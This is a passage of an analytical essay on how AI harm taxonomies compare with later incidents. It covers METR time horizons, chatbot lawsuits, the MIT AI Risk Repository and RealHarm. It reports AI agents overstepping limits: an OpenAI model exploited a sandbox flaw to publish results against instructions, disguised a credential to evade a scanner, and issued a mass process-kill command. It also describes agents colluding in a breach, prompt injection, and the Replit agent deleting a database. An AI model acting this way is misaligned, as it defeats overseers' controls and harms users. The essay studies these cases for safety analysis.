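Two of the October cases are about long use. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months and that they developed "AI-induced psychosis" (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). This is one side's account, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which announced the cases in a press release, represents the plaintiffs.

The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often chatbots cause such harm. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026, and some of them would have become seriously ill anyway. Someone who is becoming delusional may also spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness.

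#### Evidence on dependence and delusion

Most of the available figures come from OpenAI and concern the model's replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. OpenAI also reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

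If the tests are sound, the weakness that OpenAI admitted in August was much smaller by October. The 50% figure means that half of the earlier model's replies in tests on emotional dependence fell short of the company's own standard. But the test conversations were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower.

These figures cannot show whether people become dependent on a chatbot, or lose touch with reality, after months of replies that each meet the standard. To find out, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot. OpenAI's admission is good evidence that safeguards weakened in long conversations, but the claims that ChatGPT caused psychosis or suicide are still allegations.

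OpenAI has since tried to address risk that "only becomes clear over time" by giving the model short summaries of safety-related context. OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Memory helps here because without it, someone could describe a crisis in one chat, open another, and get replies from a model with no information about the first. But the summaries can be wrong. In OpenAI's evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so the same precautions should apply to them as to any other stored note.

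### METR's time horizons

Long tasks also give harm time to build up, and people have more reason to assign them as agents get better at completing them. METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures this with a "time horizon". It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

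P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For example, with h at two hours and b at 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

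METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Counting back at that rate from OpenAI's o3 gives a horizon of about two minutes at the end of 2021, when DeepMind published its list. The later values come from METR and from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
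|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR changed its set of tasks and corrected an error in its method during this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, growth was faster than people close to the work expected. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low.

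Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The models were also succeeding at nearly all the tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Without them, one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

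METR published new results in November 2026 from much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

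Results from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's series greatly overestimate the length of task an AI system can do in practice.

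Naam has a good point about forecasts. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real work depends on other people and on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR makes the same distinction and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. But a low success rate is not entirely reassuring for the study of harm, because an agent that fails an eight-hour task has still run commands, and a time horizon does not measure what those commands did.

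### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model is best known for disproving a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it also did things that OpenAI's tests had not prepared the company for.

In one case, the model found an improvement while competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for submissions on GitHub. Its sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at this point, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and published its result.

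The failure resembles a prompt injection, because the model followed text it had read instead of an instruction from the people it was working for, although nobody had tried to trick it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to obtain them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer detected it. The model described this as a way round the scanner in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

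OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, because models had been worse at this on long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

These safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. One was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on a machine, which timed out before it could run. If OpenAI called it minor for that reason, the rating depended partly on luck.

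On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored limited access. The same day, it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. That breach came from tests with some safeguards switched off, so it does not contradict the report. But the new monitor protects people only where OpenAI uses it.

### The arithmetic of repetition

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Repetition alone would cause some of this, because an error rate that is excellent for a single answer can be far too high for a long task. If each step has a probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful step in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a run of 500 steps, that chance is about 39% if p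 is 0.1% and over 99% if p is 1%. To keep it below 5%, a developer would have to reduce p to about one in 10,000.

In practice, errors often cluster in particular tasks instead of occurring independently. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Harmful steps may cluster in the same way. Suppose the average chance of harm is still 0.1% per step, but all the harm happens in 1% of runs, where each step has a 10% chance of causing it. Then only about 1% of 500-step runs include any harm, compared with 39% if harmful steps were independent.

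But each of those runs would contain about 50 harmful steps, so the total is the same. Clustering helps a great deal if a single harmful step is a disaster, such as deleting a company's only database, because far fewer users suffer one. It helps much less if the damage from each step adds up. Clustering also makes the problem harder to find, because a developer who tried 50 complete runs would have about a 60% chance of not seeing a single bad one.

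Errors can also become more likely as a run goes on. One wrong step stays in the context window and influences later ones, as the Saturday table did, and OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. If the chance of harm starts at 0.1% per step and rises steadily to 1% by step 500, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 94%. A developer who tested only short runs and applied the formula would have expected 39%.

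The formula also treats harm as a random slip. The model that got out of its sandbox kept looking for a way out for an hour, and each failed attempt could teach it something useful for the next. On the other hand, an agent can notice and correct a mistake, and a monitor can stop a run after the first bad step. The formula doesn't account for these possibilities either.

Finally, some harm comes from a combination of steps and is visible only to someone looking at the whole sequence. If every step in the disguised-credential case was acceptable by itself, then p is zero for each step and the formula gives a zero chance of harm.

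### Overreliance and "a coherent identity over time"

DeepMind's 2021 list is more useful for long conversations with a chatbot than for most of the later harms. In the closest category, human-computer interaction, Weidinger and colleagues warned that people might rely too much on a chatbot that seemed human, tell it intimate things and be open to manipulation. The lawsuits of October 2026 include claims of psychological manipulation and invasion of privacy.

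In that category, the harm comes from the system's resemblance to a person, so the obvious remedy is to make it seem less human. This could still help someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot. It would do less to stop safeguards from weakening over hundreds of messages, because a chatbot with a flat, mechanical style still generates each reply from a context window full of its earlier ones.

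Weidinger and colleagues also warned that users might credit a chatbot with "a coherent identity over time". This belief was mistaken when a system started each session with no record of the last, but memory features have made it partly true. If a user mentions an exam in May and the chatbot asks about it in June, the user is right to think that something has carried over. The chatbot is drawing on saved text, which may leave out what matters most. It could ask about the exam and have no record of the night the user described wanting to die. Developers have to explain what a chatbot keeps and what it loses, because telling users that it has no continuity would no longer be accurate.

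The closest category for a poisoned memory is misinformation, or information hazards if the attacker uses the memory to steal data. Neither category would lead a developer to ask who can write to the memory or how long an entry lasts. The limits of the technology do not excuse this omission, because BlenderBot 2.0 already had long-term memory in 2021.

The omission of long autonomous tasks is largely excusable, because DeepMind's paper left out risks that seemed several years off, and a system with a time horizon of about two minutes could not do much unattended. The paper's closest passage warns about blind trust in a chatbot, which suggests teaching users to be more careful. But the user in the contest had clearly told the model where to post its results, and more caution about machines that seem human would not have made the model follow that instruction.

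The boxed examples in the 2021 paper each show one prompt and one reply. A single exchange can show a slur or a wrong diagnosis, but not harm that depends on earlier interactions, such as the hundredth agreeable answer to someone who has stopped sleeping, or a payment in May caused by a note saved in March. Tests that sample single replies have the same limit. They can also miss rare failures. If 0.1% of replies fail, a developer who checks 1,000 has a 37% chance of finding no failures.

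## How the 2021 categories fit later records of harm

EchoLeak, the Replit deletion and the Hugging Face breach fit DeepMind's 2021 categories badly, but a few striking cases can't show how common such misfits are. About 42% of the risks in a larger collection, compiled from published lists of possible AI risks, are of kinds that the 2021 categories do not cover. In a collection of incidents that people have reported, however, the kinds of harmful text that DeepMind described still predominate.

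### The AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks compiled from existing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it. Their searches found 17,288 articles and reports, of which 43 met their criteria. Experts and readers later suggested more, and 31 of those qualified, for a total of 74 documents. The researchers extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping each author's wording.

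They sorted the risks with a method called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. Choose an existing list that already works fairly well.
2. Place as many risks as possible in its categories.
3. Look for common themes among the risks left over.
4. Add or change categories to make room for them, and repeat until every relevant risk has a place.

For step 1, they chose the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy because it was unusually comprehensive and researchers often cited it and its related papers. They also used descriptions from the 2021 version, which had 1,106 citations by November 2025, more than any other document they could look up. Their work is quite a good test of the 2021 categories, though nobody designed it as one.

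The leftover risks mostly concerned failures and limitations of the AI system, attacks on its security, and competition between developers or weak governance. The final list has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The first six are recognisably DeepMind's six areas, although "information hazards" has become "privacy and security". The seventh, on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, is new.

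Slattery and colleagues also recorded which subdomains each document covers, and the 2021 taxonomy covers 13 of the 24. Based on their rounded figures, the other 11 contain about 42% of the risks they could classify. The new seventh domain accounts for 26%, security attacks for 7%, weak governance for 4% and loss of human autonomy for 3%. Competition between developers and the pollution of public information account for about 1% each.

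Treating language models as text generators does not explain this 42%. Opaque models and weak regulation are problems whether or not a model uses tools, and DeepMind's researchers wrote about language models, while many of the 74 documents are about AI in general. Five subdomains bear most directly on attacks and agents: security, goals that conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, and interactions between several agents. Together they contain about 30% of the classified risks, including many that involve neither attacks nor agents, such as a hospital system that ranks patients efficiently but unjustly.

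The 2021 list also compares well with its successors. The median document covers eight subdomains, and only ten of the 74 cover more than 13. This comparison is somewhat biased toward DeepMind, because Slattery and colleagues started from its categories and so drew many of the same boundaries. They acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens". The survival of DeepMind's six areas is therefore weak evidence that they were the right six. The risks that did not fit are better evidence of what the list missed, because the researchers tried to fit every risk into the old categories first.

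One person classified each risk, and nobody outside the team has checked whether others would classify them the same way. Each risk counts once for every document that lists it, and a document that divides a subject into many risks adds more entries than one that covers it in a paragraph. The shares measure how much people write about each kind of risk, which may have little to do with how often the harms happen.

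### Where the later harms would go

Slattery and colleagues did not classify the cases below. The matches are approximate and rest on their descriptions of each subdomain.

| Case | Closest subdomain | On the 2021 list? | Share of classified risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | No | 7% | 34% |
| Replit deletion | Lack of capability or robustness | No | 8% | 56% |
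| Hugging Face breach | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | No | 7% | 49% |
| GTG-1002 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes | 5% | 60% |
| Long conversations with a chatbot | Overreliance and unsafe use | Yes | 4% | 33% |

Unlike DeepMind's list, the security subdomain allows for an attacker who is not the user. Its description covers poisoned training data, weaknesses in chips and programming tools, and outside tools that an adversary might control. Indirect prompt injection is close to the last of these. But the description discusses instructions to a model only as prompts that an attacker crafts to get unsafe output, and does not mention instructions placed in a web page or an email.

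The Replit deletion fits the subdomain on capability and robustness because that includes design oversights, especially missing technical safeguards. The subdomain also covers the lack of a confirmation step that would have saved the £80 deposit. However, it also includes failures on unfamiliar data, poor moral reasoning and ordinary bugs. A developer who had tested a model's accuracy might therefore mark the subdomain as done without checking the payment tool.

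The 2021 list already had a category for GTG-1002, and the new list's category fits it little better. Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by cause, as "human", "AI system" or "other". They attribute 76% of the risks in the cyberattack subdomain to humans. In GTG-1002, people chose the targets and Claude did most of the work, so labelling the attack "human" would leave out what was new about it. "Other" includes interactions between people and AI systems, but it also includes every risk whose cause is unclear.

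None of the 24 subdomains is specifically about memory that lasts between sessions. A poisoned memory would probably go under security, and a false note the model made up would probably go under robustness or misinformation.

#### Risks from several agents

The subdomain on interactions between AI agents seems to be a later addition. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version came out in August 2024 with 43 documents, and three updates added 13, nine and nine more. If the documents are listed in the order the team added them, all five that discuss multi-agent risks arrived in the last two updates, in April and December 2025. All five date from 2024 or later, and they make up only 7% of the documents with usable risks.

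One of the five is entirely about this subject. Hammond (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguishes three ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In one experiment, some driving models had learned American customs for letting emergency vehicles pass and others had learned Indian ones. They blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, though all of them were supposed to clear it.
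- In *conflict*, agents with different goals compete in harmful ways, for example over shared resources.
- In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people do not want them to, for example to get round safeguards.

The Hugging Face breach is a clear case of collusion among agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Hammond had published a list of multi-agent risks 17 months before the breach. Most of the harms on DeepMind's 2021 list involve only one model and the people who use it or are affected by its text.

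### Misuse that OpenAI did not expect

Lists of possible risks depend on what their authors think of. Records of misuse and accidents are a check on that, though they have their own biases. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published three months after DeepMind's list, compared the misuse OpenAI had prepared for with the misuse it had found among its customers.

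OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. But the "hundreds of actors" it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common. It had anticipated spam, at least, which was among the abuses for which it threatened to cut off access in 2020, so part of the surprise was how common the misuse was.

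OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved long misleading articles. In a pilot study, these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts spreading or promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

All the examples concern text, and they would fit easily into DeepMind's categories of toxic language, scams and misinformation. The text-generator framing therefore matched what OpenAI was seeing in early 2022, even though OpenAI had guessed wrong about which text people would want. OpenAI gave no counts by type and could report only the misuse it caught. But it had first built its detection systems to look for political content and malware, which should have made those look more common than they were, so its surprise at finding other kinds of misuse is more believable.

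### What RealHarm counts

The company Giskard produced a more systematic record, *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by reviewing more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and keeping 68. An incident had to involve a system that takes in text and returns text, such as a chatbot, and be capable of harming the organisation that deployed the system. A substantial part of the conversation also had to be public.

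The first two columns below come from the summary Le Jeune and colleagues published with the dataset. The third is a rough match with DeepMind's areas.

| RealHarm category | Share | Closest area on the 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | 33% | Misinformation harms |
| Interaction disconnect (replies that ignore the context) | 12% | None |
| Operational disruption, including prompt injection | 10% | None |
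| Brand-damaging conduct | 9% | None |
| Unsettling interaction | 9% | None |
| Bias and discrimination | 8% | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity |
| Criminal conduct | 7% | Misinformation harms (leading users to illegal acts) |
| Violence and toxicity | 7% | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity |
| Misguidance of vulnerable people | 5% | Misinformation harms (poor medical or other advice) |

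The shares are presumably of all the labels rather than of the 68 incidents, because they add up to 100% even though an incident can belong to several categories. On this match, 60% of the labels fit a category on the 2021 list. Most of the other 40% has little to do with agents. A chatbot that ignores a question, gets angry with a customer or insults the company that runs it still does harm through text. DeepMind's researchers listed harms to people and society, while Le Jeune and colleagues counted harms to companies. Only operational disruption, with 10% of the labels, is close to one of the later harms. In these cases, a user manipulates the system into breaking its rules, which is the direct form of prompt injection.

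A system with tools can still do a great deal of harm through the text it generates. In one of the incidents, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that Maria Renske Schaake, a Dutch politician, was a terrorist according to some governments. Although BlenderBot could search the internet, the harm was a false statement, which fits the 2021 category of misinformation exactly.

RealHarm cannot show whether text does more harm than actions, because its selection rule excludes most actions. An agent that deletes a database while nobody is talking to it would not qualify. The dataset also came out in April 2025, before the Replit deletion and the publication of EchoLeak. Companies can keep their failures quiet, and a leak that leaves no trace in the conversation will rarely be reported in the news. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that the dataset is too small to use as a quantitative benchmark. In 87% of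 the incidents, the main damage was to a reputation, probably in large part because the dataset counts only incidents that became public.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether existing filters would have caught the 68 conversations. The Perspective API, which Solaiman and Dennison had used in 2021 to score GPT-3's toxicity, flagged seven, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged eight. GPT-4o caught 61 when the researchers gave it their own categories and the whole conversation, but it also wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless conversations. Most filters did badly because they assessed messages out of context, could not check facts and lacked information about what a particular company would want its chatbot to avoid. A measure of offensive wording therefore misses most harms even when the harm is entirely in the text.

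### Two larger sets of incidents

Two of the documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository are lists that researchers built from incidents. The repository describes one, by Li and colleagues (2025), as drawing on 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI. The other, which Stanley and Lettie wrote for the research organisation MITRE in 2024, draws on 135 chatbot incidents.

Slattery and colleagues coded these lists and DeepMind's 2021 list by subdomain. Li and colleagues' list covers 15 subdomains. DeepMind's covers 12 of those, leaving out pollution of public information, loss of human autonomy, and lack of capability or robustness. The MITRE list covers six, and DeepMind's leaves out only lack of capability or robustness. Neither Li and colleagues' list nor MITRE's has an entry under security attacks, conflicting goals or risks from several agents.

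This is the best evidence in favour of the 2021 taxonomy. Researchers who started from real incidents instead of their own expectations found mostly the same kinds of harm that DeepMind had listed, including several it had labelled "anticipated". However, the evidence shows only which subdomains appear, not how many of the 499 or 135 incidents fall into each. Chatbots also had hundreds of millions of users at a time when few people used agents, so there were far more opportunities for chatbot incidents.

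Misinformation and other harmful text may well still make up the largest share of reported cases, but misinformation is the smallest domain in the lists of possible risks, with 5% of the entries. The shares can differ because a taxonomy lists each kind of risk once, however many people it affects. A false answer is one entry, while a security specialist can easily list a dozen ways to attack a model.

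Neither figure measures severity. RealHarm has about 3.3 times as many labels for misinformation as for operational disruption, so the two categories would do equal total damage if the average disruption were 3.3 times as harmful as the average case of misinformation. Le Jeune and colleagues found that disruptions tended to have more serious consequences for companies, but they had only a handful of cases. Misinformation can also do serious damage. One factual error in a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of its parent company, Alphabet. A count of incidents would include that error, a rude reply to a customer and an intrusion into 41 servers as one case each.

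### Lists that start from actions or attackers

DeepMind's researchers later revised their view of the risks, as the coding by Slattery and colleagues shows. The 2021 and 2022 taxonomies cover the same 13 subdomains. A 2023 paper on evaluating generative AI, also with Weidinger as first author, adds two: the pollution of public information and systems whose goals conflict with human ones.

The larger change came in 2024 with *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Gabriel and Kenton, who had both worked on the 2021 list, helped write it. The 2024 paper defines an assistant by the actions it takes for a user, whereas the 2021 paper defined a language agent by its restriction to text. Nine of the 16 subdomains it covers were on the 2021 list, including privacy, misinformation, fraud and overreliance. The other seven include security attacks, conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities and lack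 of robustness, which are the closest to EchoLeak, the Hugging Face breach and the Replit deletion.

Security specialists started from attacks and vulnerabilities rather than harms. Le Jeune and colleagues mention two of their lists. MITRE's ATLAS sorts the tactics that real adversaries have used against AI systems, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists the most critical vulnerabilities in applications that use language models. Microsoft's 2025 list of agent failures belongs with these. In its case study of a poisoned memory, the harm was ordinary data theft, and only the way it happened was new. A list of harms can leave out how they happen and still be complete by its own standard, but a developer needs that information to prevent the theft.

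The 2024 assistants report suggests that the framing mattered in 2021. Some of the same researchers, at the same company, started from a new definition of the system as one that acts, and they identified most of the missing kinds of harm. But they also had more than two years of new evidence. By 2024, people had publicly demonstrated prompt injection, and developers were routinely connecting models to tools. A fairer test of the framing would use only ideas already in print in 2021.

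## Framings that would have anticipated the missed harms

By the end of 2021, people in several fields had published ideas that bear on the harms missing from DeepMind's list. This section compares five: agency, computer security, system safety, dangerous capabilities, and speech as a kind of action. Any of them can look prophetic in hindsight, so a fair comparison should count an idea only if someone stated it in print before 2022 and it leads to a prediction specific enough that a tester would know what to try. For example, a tester could put an instruction in a web page and see whether the model follows it. This standard excludes general warnings that powerful systems may behave in unexpected ways.

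### Agency

Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics of more agentic systems: *underspecification* (having a goal but no instructions for reaching it), *directness of impact*, *goal-directedness* and *long-term planning*. They call a factory robot autonomous because it can run for months without an operator, but they don't call it an agent because it only does what the factory set it up to do.

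The characteristics matter most in combination. A timer that turns on the heating at six acts directly but leaves nothing to interpretation. GPT-3 could interpret a vague request in many ways, but the result was usually a draft. Replit's agent interpreted plain-English requests and ran the resulting commands on a live database, so it could do damage before Lemkin knew.

Chan and colleagues published their account in 2023, too late to inform the 2021 taxonomies, but its main ideas are older. They cite a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that a system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining power over its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues described side effects and reward hacking in 2016, and the WebGPT team applied similar reasoning to a language model in December 2021. These texts suggest testing a model by giving it a task it cannot complete properly, rewarding it for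 the result, and seeing what else it tries. OpenAI accidentally ran a similar test in July 2026.

The agency framing also applies to long conversations. Chan and colleagues cite 2020 research by Krueger and others showing that a system trained to predict what users like may change those users' interests instead of improving its predictions. A chatbot trained on approval could do the same over several months. Nobody has shown that this explains the cases in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

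Someone who thought only about agency would have had no reason to expect prompt injection. The four characteristics describe how a system pursues a goal and do not cover who wrote the text it processes. Chan and colleagues discuss the loss of collective control, systems that game their rewards, and an algorithm that may have raised American rents, but not hostile input, although prompt injection had been publicly known since September 2022.

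### Computer security

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege in 1975, and Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. Someone who applied these ideas to a language model in 2021 would have asked who could supply text to it and what it had permission to do. If the model compares restaurants, any restaurant owner can supply text, and the model can use whatever tools the developer has connected. The obvious test is to add an instruction to a restaurant's page, and Greshake and colleagues did essentially this in 2023.

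Programmers also knew that hostile text can do damage long after it is entered. In one form of SQL injection, an attacker enters SQL code as a surname, the website stores it safely, and another program runs it weeks later. Text planted in an agent's memory can do harm in the same way when the agent reads it in a later session and follows it as an instruction.

But few people seem to have applied these ideas to language models. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) says that existing methods of threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) concentrated more on attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data, than on hostile web pages. The researchers were promoting a different method, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap, but the dates fit their account. Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May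 2022, almost two years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

Least privilege also helps when there is no attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. Their rule would have prevented the Replit deletion, although they gave no reason to expect that an agent would delete a database on its own initiative.

### System safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, became well known for investigating the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Some of its software came from an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had the same software fault. The fault did no harm in the Therac-20 because that machine had hardware that cut the power if the settings were wrong. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25.

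In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system and cannot be assessed by examining its parts one at a time. Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Her method is to list the actions that a controller, human or machine, can take, and to ask when it would be dangerous to omit each action, to take it, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

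An analyst who asked these questions about the restaurant deposit would find that the system could pay for the wrong night, pay before the user has agreed to the booking, or pay twice for the same table. The analyst could then propose a confirmation step without knowing anything about language models.

Leveson also points out that a controller acts on a picture of the situation, and accidents follow when the picture is wrong. Examples of wrong pictures include a false note in an assistant's memory and Lemkin's belief that Replit kept separate databases for testing and for the live application.

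Dinan and colleagues came fairly close to this view in 2021. They wanted to define safety as the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats, rather than as the absence of risk. However, the tools they released were quick checks on a chatbot's replies, modelled on the tests programmers run on software, and did not cover the whole system that their definition described.

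Leveson's method is less useful against an attacker who controls the system. The method assumes that the people in charge want to prevent the accident, but the operators behind GTG-1002 wanted the intrusion.

### Dangerous capabilities

Another approach is to start from what a model can do and estimate how much harm would follow if someone misused it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation, which covers breaking out of a restricted environment and running copies of itself elsewhere. The paper recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. One co-author, Gabriel, had also worked on DeepMind's 2021 list.

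The cyber-offence entry in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" fits GTG-1002 well. It describes a model that finds weaknesses, writes code to exploit them, and makes effective decisions once inside a network. The paper also recommends testing a model with and without outside tools, and testing again if a developer gives it more tools after release.

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. EchoLeak, the Replit deletion and even GTG-1002 fell far below that scale. Shevlane and colleagues also left out harm from models that do important tasks badly, reasoning that ordinary accuracy tests already cover it. They omitted generally useful capabilities such as browsing the internet, although browsing exposes a model to hostile pages.

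Most of this work appeared too late to count as anticipating the harms, but Shevlane and colleagues cite an earlier report on deliberate misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and others (2018). The report predicted that attackers would less often have to choose between attacking many targets crudely and attacking a few with skill, because AI would do some of the skilled work. The reports from 2025 and 2026 support this specific prediction. A tester could have measured how many hours of an expert's work a model replaced. The Codex team tested pieces of malware in 2021 but not a whole attack.

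### Speech as action

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often use words to do something rather than to describe something. When an authorized person says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" at a launch, the ship gets that name. The sentence is neither true nor false, but it can fail. If a passer-by grabs the bottle and shouts a different name, the ship does not get that name, because the passer-by has no authority to name it.

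Like naming a ship in Austin's example, sending a request to a booking program is an act, and the request is neither true nor false. But the program checks only the format, so it would accept a ship's name from a passer-by with no authority to name it, as long as the spelling was right. A reader of Austin in 2021 could therefore have asked what an assistant's output would cause to happen, and whether anything checked the speaker's authority.

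Dinan and colleagues cited Austin for the idea that speakers build meaning together in conversation, and used it to explain why "I agree with you!" can be a harmful reply. They did not apply the idea to Siri's reply about the alarm, which reported an action Siri had just carried out.

In Austin's theory, an order depends on the speaker's authority, which is the check missing in prompt injection. But the theory also suggests that an order given without authority will fail, whereas a language model may follow it.

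### How the framings compare

The table below grades each framing only on what people had published before 2022.

| Framing | Prompt injection | Harm nobody asked for | Autonomous misuse | Memory and long use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | No: it concerns how a system pursues a goal, not who wrote its input | Yes: vague goals and direct action lead to side effects and gamed scores | Partly: attacks need less human work, but the early texts are about wrong goals, not bad users | Partly: a system may gradually change its users, but nothing suggests planted notes |
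| Computer security | Yes: anyone who can write what the model reads may be able to use its permissions | Partly: least privilege limits the damage but gives no reason to expect the mistake | Partly: attackers automate what they can, but nothing suggests that a model would supply the skill | Partly: stored text can do harm later, but nothing suggests that safeguards weaken |
| System safety | Partly: the web page appears as an input, but the analyst looks mainly for errors, not attacks | Yes: asking when each action is dangerous reveals the missing confirmation step | No: it assumes that the people in charge want to prevent harm | Partly: a false note is a wrong picture of the situation, but long chats are not covered |
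| Dangerous capabilities | No: being easy to mislead is a weakness, not a capability | No: the 2018 report is about deliberate misuse | Yes: skilled attacks become cheap enough to repeat on many targets | No: the 2018 report does not consider what a system stores |
| Speech as action | Partly: it raises the question of authority but implies that the order would fail | Partly: words can act directly, but nothing indicates which will go wrong | No: it has nothing to do with cost or scale | No: it does not deal with stored text or repeated errors |

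These grades are judgements, and a stricter reader could change several of the "partly" cells to "no". An agency framing would have anticipated unrequested harm but probably not prompt injection. Kenton and colleagues, the WebGPT team, and Chan and colleagues all thought carefully about systems that pursue goals, and all of them missed hostile text. A security framing would have anticipated prompt injection, and it would also have helped with unrequested harm, because least privilege protects people from an agent's mistakes as well as from attackers.

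None of the five framings would have fully anticipated the harms from memory and long use. Security specialists could have predicted the poisoned note, but no framing would have led anyone to expect a chatbot's safeguards to weaken after hundreds of messages. The nearest thing to a warning in 2021 was the Codex team's experiment with buggy code.

### False alarms

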